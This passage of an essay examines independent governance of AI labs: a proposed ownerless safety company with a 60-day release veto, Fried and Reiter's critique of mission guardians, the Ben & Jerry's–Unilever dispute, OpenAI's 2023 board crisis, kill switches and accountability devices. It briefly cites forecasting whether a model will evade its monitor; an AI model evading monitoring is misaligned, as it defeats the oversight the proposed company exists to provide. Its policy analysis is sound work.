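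Governments could also take the less drastic step of withholding benefits. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest giving companies with stronger governance preference for public contracts, or lighter regulation such as less frequent scrutiny of their safety tests. At the other extreme, a regulator could require every AI developer to hold a federal charter and revoke the charter of any developer that behaved unsafely. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that an impressive corporate structure may lead regulators to relax too soon. A government that rewarded labs for having an orphan safety company would therefore need to check what the company could see and what it could stop, as well as who held its shares.

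The size of the penalty also matters. If releasing the model early would lose a lab a $500 million public contract, the lab would still be better off releasing it, because waiting would cost $1.1 billion. Losing its permission to operate could be a large enough penalty to make waiting the better choice.

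## Who would hold an ownerless safety company to account?

The protections that stop a lab from controlling an orphan safety company would also protect its directors from everyone else. The directors would choose their own successors, rely on money already in the trust and lose their seats only for misconduct. If they approved every model after a careless review, or delayed every model because they disliked the lab, no shareholder could vote them out.

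Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, warn against this kind of freedom in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). They study mission guardians, self-appointed people who may override a company's investors for the sake of a social mission. They call these guardians "agents without principals". A principal is the person an agent works for, who can normally dismiss the agent.

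### Too little or too much

A company can tie a manager's pay to its profits, but no formula measures how much it has benefited humanity, so mission guardians have no financial incentive to do the job well. They also have no boss who can replace them.

Most critics expect such guardians to do too little, giving way because the company needs investors' money, its employees own shares and its founders are hard to replace. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but argue that guardians may also do too much. They use the term "double trouble" only for guardians who harm investors and also defeat their own mission. Harm to investors alone might mean that the arrangement was working, since guardians exist partly to give up profit.

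Fried and Reiter find only three companies that combine outside investors with guardians whose mission could conflict sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Patagonia, Bosch and Mozilla, which have no such investors. They also leave out Hershey, because the trust that controls the chocolate company uses its profits to support a school, so the trust's interests are much the same as the investors'. The guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI were "fully insulated", meaning that investors had no legal way to take away their power, and both arrangements broke down in public.

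### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. By 1999 its share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought it. To win the deal, Unilever accepted an unusual board, with nine of the 11 seats held by independent directors who elected their own successors. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to.

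Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the brand, and could block any use of the trademark that it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand. Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, stressed that the board was permanent: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The former directors quote the remark in the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

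For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. The directors say, for example, that their objections saved a Vermont factory the chief executive proposed closing in 2008.

The peace ended in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. The board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, had decided that selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank was inconsistent with the brand. The chief executive also promised to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", a promise the board publicly disowned. It was hard to keep because Israeli law did not allow a company selling in Israel to refuse to sell in the settlements.

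Fried and Reiter say that the board acted over Unilever's objections, but the former directors say that Unilever at first supported the decision to stop the sales. Either way, Unilever suffered for it. At least six American states told their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by handing over the rights to the business in Israel and the West Bank, including the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. Zinger no longer needed a licence and could continue indefinitely the sales that the directors had tried to end.

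The board sued Unilever that July and settled in December. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups that Mittal would choose, and later agreed to spend $2 million a year on Palestinian almonds for at least ten years. In 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking the donations and censoring statements about Gaza. The board later added complaints about planned criticism of President Trump and the removal of a chief executive who had cooperated with the board. Unilever denied the claims. In June 2025 it stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's charity, after a dispute over an audit.

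Unilever completed the spin-off of its ice cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum promptly imposed a nine-year term limit on Ben & Jerry's independent directors and counted the years they had already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. That left two directors, both linked to the parent company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

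On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, though they could still challenge the new eligibility rules (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). Days later the company announced three new independent directors and a plan to replace the foundation. Cohen called the appointments improper, while a spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

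In September Magnum accused Mittal of having been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" as chair (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry’s Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation. Either the 2000 terms left the owner unable to remove a bad chair unless her colleagues agreed, or the accusation is false and an owner has attacked the reputation of someone who resisted it. In December Cohen was still campaigning against Magnum (Brady's *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*, 2026).

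The directors who were supposedly safe from removal lost their seats after the owner changed the bylaws. Fried and Reiter reply that the change may be unlawful, and that for more than four years everyone behaved as if the directors were safe. An orphan safety company would be less exposed to this tactic, because the lab would not be its shareholder and could not rewrite its constitution. The company could also sue on its own contract with the lab, so its directors would not have to rely on the lab's right to sue.

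### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's crisis lasted less than a week. At the time, a nonprofit's board controlled the business, and Microsoft held 49% of the business's equity. OpenAI had told investors it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and director, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes beforehand. Greg Brockman, the board's chair, resigned in protest. That left four directors: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive.

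Investors and senior managers pressed the four directors to bring Altman back. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told them that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. On Sunday the board named a new interim chief executive, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. By Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signatories included Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman, and Mira Murati, the board's first choice as interim chief executive.

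On Wednesday the board gave in and Altman returned. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to stay. Sutskever and Murati, reportedly among the company's more safety-minded leaders, later left and founded competitors. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors nearly wiped out the investors and may well have made OpenAI less safe.

### How much can three companies prove?

Two breakdowns in two fully insulated companies are too few to establish how often such arrangements fail. Even if the companies were a random sample, which they are not, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 16% to 100%. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's also lasted 21 years before it broke down.

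The number of cases depends on the definition. The Reuters trustees could also override investors, but the list omits them, perhaps because an independent news agency was also good for business. If it was a failure to let the Thomson family take control in 2008, the trustees' mistake was doing too little.

Some of the harm at Unilever may have had causes other than the dispute. The company lost almost $10 billion of market value shortly around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results at about the same time. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, long enough for many other things to move the share price. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, after a failed bid for part of the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist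 investor. The dispute surely hurt Unilever, but nobody has isolated how much.

The OpenAI directors' motives are no clearer. They complained publicly about Altman's candour, and safety was apparently only part of their concern. We also don't know how safe OpenAI would have become if they had never fired him.

Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to one of the disputes the paper covers. He does not name the dispute or the side that called him. His argument may still be right, but readers should check the contested parts of the Ben & Jerry's story against the directors' account, especially where the paper relies on Unilever's court filings.

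A bigger difficulty is that the same events support a nearly opposite lesson, that the guardians had too little power. They could start a fight but couldn't win it, because Unilever could transfer the Israeli business and OpenAI's employees could leave. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to investors would have started either fight, and they are probably right. But such directors might not have resisted the owners over anything else either.

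### The case for a kill switch

Fried and Reiter recommend giving stockholders a kill switch like Anthropic's original one, as it stood before the company's listing gave the deciding votes to the founders and employees. They expect the threat of its use alone to keep guardians reasonable. In Gioino's interview, Fried said that guardians under that threat could still push a company in their direction but "can't go too far". He accepted that nobody has tested the idea.

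They don't think stockholders would use the switch if humanity were really in danger. Stockholders would want to survive too, and those who didn't care might still fear public anger or government intervention. A high threshold would also stop a few impatient funds from acting alone. Investors dislike guardians they can never remove, so more companies might accept guardians if a switch came with them.

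The case against the switch is that stockholders have most reason to use it when a delay is most expensive, which may also be when the model is most dangerous. They may not have seen the evidence of that danger, because the lab can't safely publish everything it knows about a model's ability to attack computer networks. If the threat of the switch works, the guardians back down in private, and the public never learns that they were worried. Fried and Reiter themselves accept that a switch makes guardians more likely to do too little.

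An example shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose a safety company wants to delay ten models for 60 days each, at the earlier illustrative cost of $1.1 billion per delay. Nine of the alarms are false. The tenth delay would prevent a 10% chance of a $500 billion disaster, which makes it worth $50 billion on average. If the threat of the switch stopped all nine unnecessary delays, it would save $9.9 billion. Stopping the tenth as well would save another $1.1 billion but lose $50 billion, a net loss of $48.9 billion. The switch therefore does more good than harm only if the chance that it stops the tenth delay is below about 20%:

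$9.9 billion ÷ $48.9 billion ≈ 20%

Stockholders would need to be good at telling real alarms from false ones. They would also need to care about losses that fall on other people.

About 91% of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and the board was forced out within two days. This showed that a company can have a kill switch even if its rules don't include one. The designers of a safety company can't eliminate that kind of pressure from employees, so a formal kill switch would add to it.

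A kill switch also combines the power to dismiss directors who have done badly with the power to end the oversight. A safety company could keep these powers separate. The public may need somebody to be able to dismiss directors, but it has much less reason to want the lab's stockholders to be able to end the oversight.

### Would a narrow veto cause the same trouble?

An orphan safety company would not run the lab, and it could not dismiss the chief executive or sell part of the business, so it would be unlikely to cause a crisis like OpenAI's. But the directors of Ben & Jerry's did not run their company either, and using one of their few, limited powers set off a five-year dispute.

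The board's powers were narrow, but they served broad purposes. The merger agreement let the social mission evolve within limits, which the two sides interpreted differently. Decisions about a trademark did not expire after a set time. The board also claimed a say over public statements made in the company's name, so every political disagreement became a dispute over who spoke for Ben & Jerry's.

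A safety company's contract could avoid these problems by limiting the veto to stated kinds of danger, allowing only one 60-day delay per model, and requiring the company to speak only for itself. If a lab with Anthropic's recent revenue released three major models a year and the directors delayed all of them, the lab would lose about $3.3 billion, or roughly 5% of its annual revenue. A bad board could therefore cost the lab a lot of money, but the loss would not destroy it. Employees would also have less reason to resign over a two-month delay than over the dismissal of a popular chief executive.

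The time limit does little to stop the directors from testing too little. They would earn the same salary whether they tested a model thoroughly or barely at all, and approving it would spare them an argument. But the public would blame them if a model they approved caused a disaster, and might never notice if they delayed one that could have helped find a cure. This would make some boards too cautious, though it would not necessarily balance the pressure to approve.

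A narrow veto could also defeat its own purpose. Fried and Reiter warn that companies without guardians will rush to take up whatever a guarded company gives up. If a less careful rival used the 60 days to overtake the lab, the delay might leave the public no safer. That would be a reason to put several labs under the same rule, though doing so would not improve the directors' judgment.

The directors may also change in ways that nobody intends. Fried and Reiter point out that the first independent directors at Ben & Jerry's had served quietly on its old board, and nobody in 2000 foresaw what their successors would do. Under the terms proposed earlier for a safety company, all the original directors would be gone after seven years, and sitting directors would have chosen each new member.

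### Accountability without the lab

Seven devices could make the directors answer to somebody other than the lab. Each gives some outsider a degree of influence over them.

| Device | What it could correct | What it costs in independence |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Neglect of the company's purpose | Whoever chooses the enforcer gains influence over the board |
| Court review | Bias, bad faith and absurd decisions | A rich lab could wear the company down with lawsuits |
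| Published reasons | Careless or inconsistent decisions | Very little, though directors may start writing to please the public |
| Fixed terms | Directors who stay too long | Directors may think about their next job as the term ends |
| Outside appointing bodies | A board that copies itself | The lab could lobby or fund the appointing bodies |
| Sunset clause | An arrangement that has failed or gone out of date | The lab could wait for it to expire |
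| Appeal to a regulator | Mistaken delays and mistaken approvals | Politicians could influence the result |

An enforcer should act when the directors neglect their work, for example by approving a model that nobody tested, but not when it merely disagrees with them. Public officials may be too busy for this. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit have the will, means or political influence to do it well. An enforcer with a single task and a budget from the trust would have more time, but it too would answer to no one unless an outside body could replace it for failing to do its job.

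Delaware's law on public benefit corporations has a useful test for court review. A director's decision about how to balance competing interests stands if the director was informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. A judge using that test could catch a director with a hidden interest in a rival lab but would leave technical judgments alone.

Review may also come too late. Under the 2022 settlement, Unilever could not unreasonably refuse the charities that Mittal chose. She named two in 2023, Unilever refused them, and an arbitrator upheld the refusal only in March 2024. A 60-day delay would end before such a process finished. The contract should therefore keep the delay in force during any challenge, and let the court's ruling guide later decisions.

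Publishing reasons is the easiest way for the directors to account for their decisions, and they should do it for approvals as well as delays. They could also publish forecasts, such as the probability that a model will evade its monitor during its first six months on sale, which outsiders could later compare with what happened. This would partly answer the complaint that no one can measure a guardian's performance, because a narrow task has results that people can score. But outsiders would learn little about how well the directors judge very rare disasters.

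Fixed terms work only if nobody can do what Magnum did and change them to remove particular people. Any new limit should apply only to directors appointed after the change.

Outside bodies, such as scientific academies and universities, could always fill three of the seven seats. They would bring in people the sitting directors might never have chosen, while the other four seats would give the board some continuity. Universities that take money or computing power from the lab should not take part. It also matters who appoints the person who selects the directors. Fried and Reiter cite a report that Magnum planned to appoint a new independent chair at Ben & Jerry's, who would then appoint the other independent directors.

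A sunset clause would let the lab wait for the veto to expire, an option that Soiefer said Unilever did not have. The danger is greatest if the veto ends unless the lab renews it. A safer version would have the outside appointing bodies review the veto every ten years and keep it in force unless two-thirds of them voted to end it.

An appeal to a regulator would put the final decision with officials who answer, at least indirectly, to voters. The regulator would have to decide within the 60 days, and should also hear appeals from the enforcer or the company's own staff against an approval. Otherwise only the lab would appeal, and the regulator would correct mistaken delays but not mistaken approvals. This device reduces the company's independence the most, because a government eager to stay ahead of rival countries might overrule every delay. No American agency currently hears such appeals,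 so a contract signed today would have to name a panel of experts instead.

If a board still failed, the enforcer could ask a court to remove all seven directors for persistent neglect or bad faith. The outside bodies would then appoint a new board, and the lab would have no vote. The veto, the contract and the money would remain in place for the new directors.
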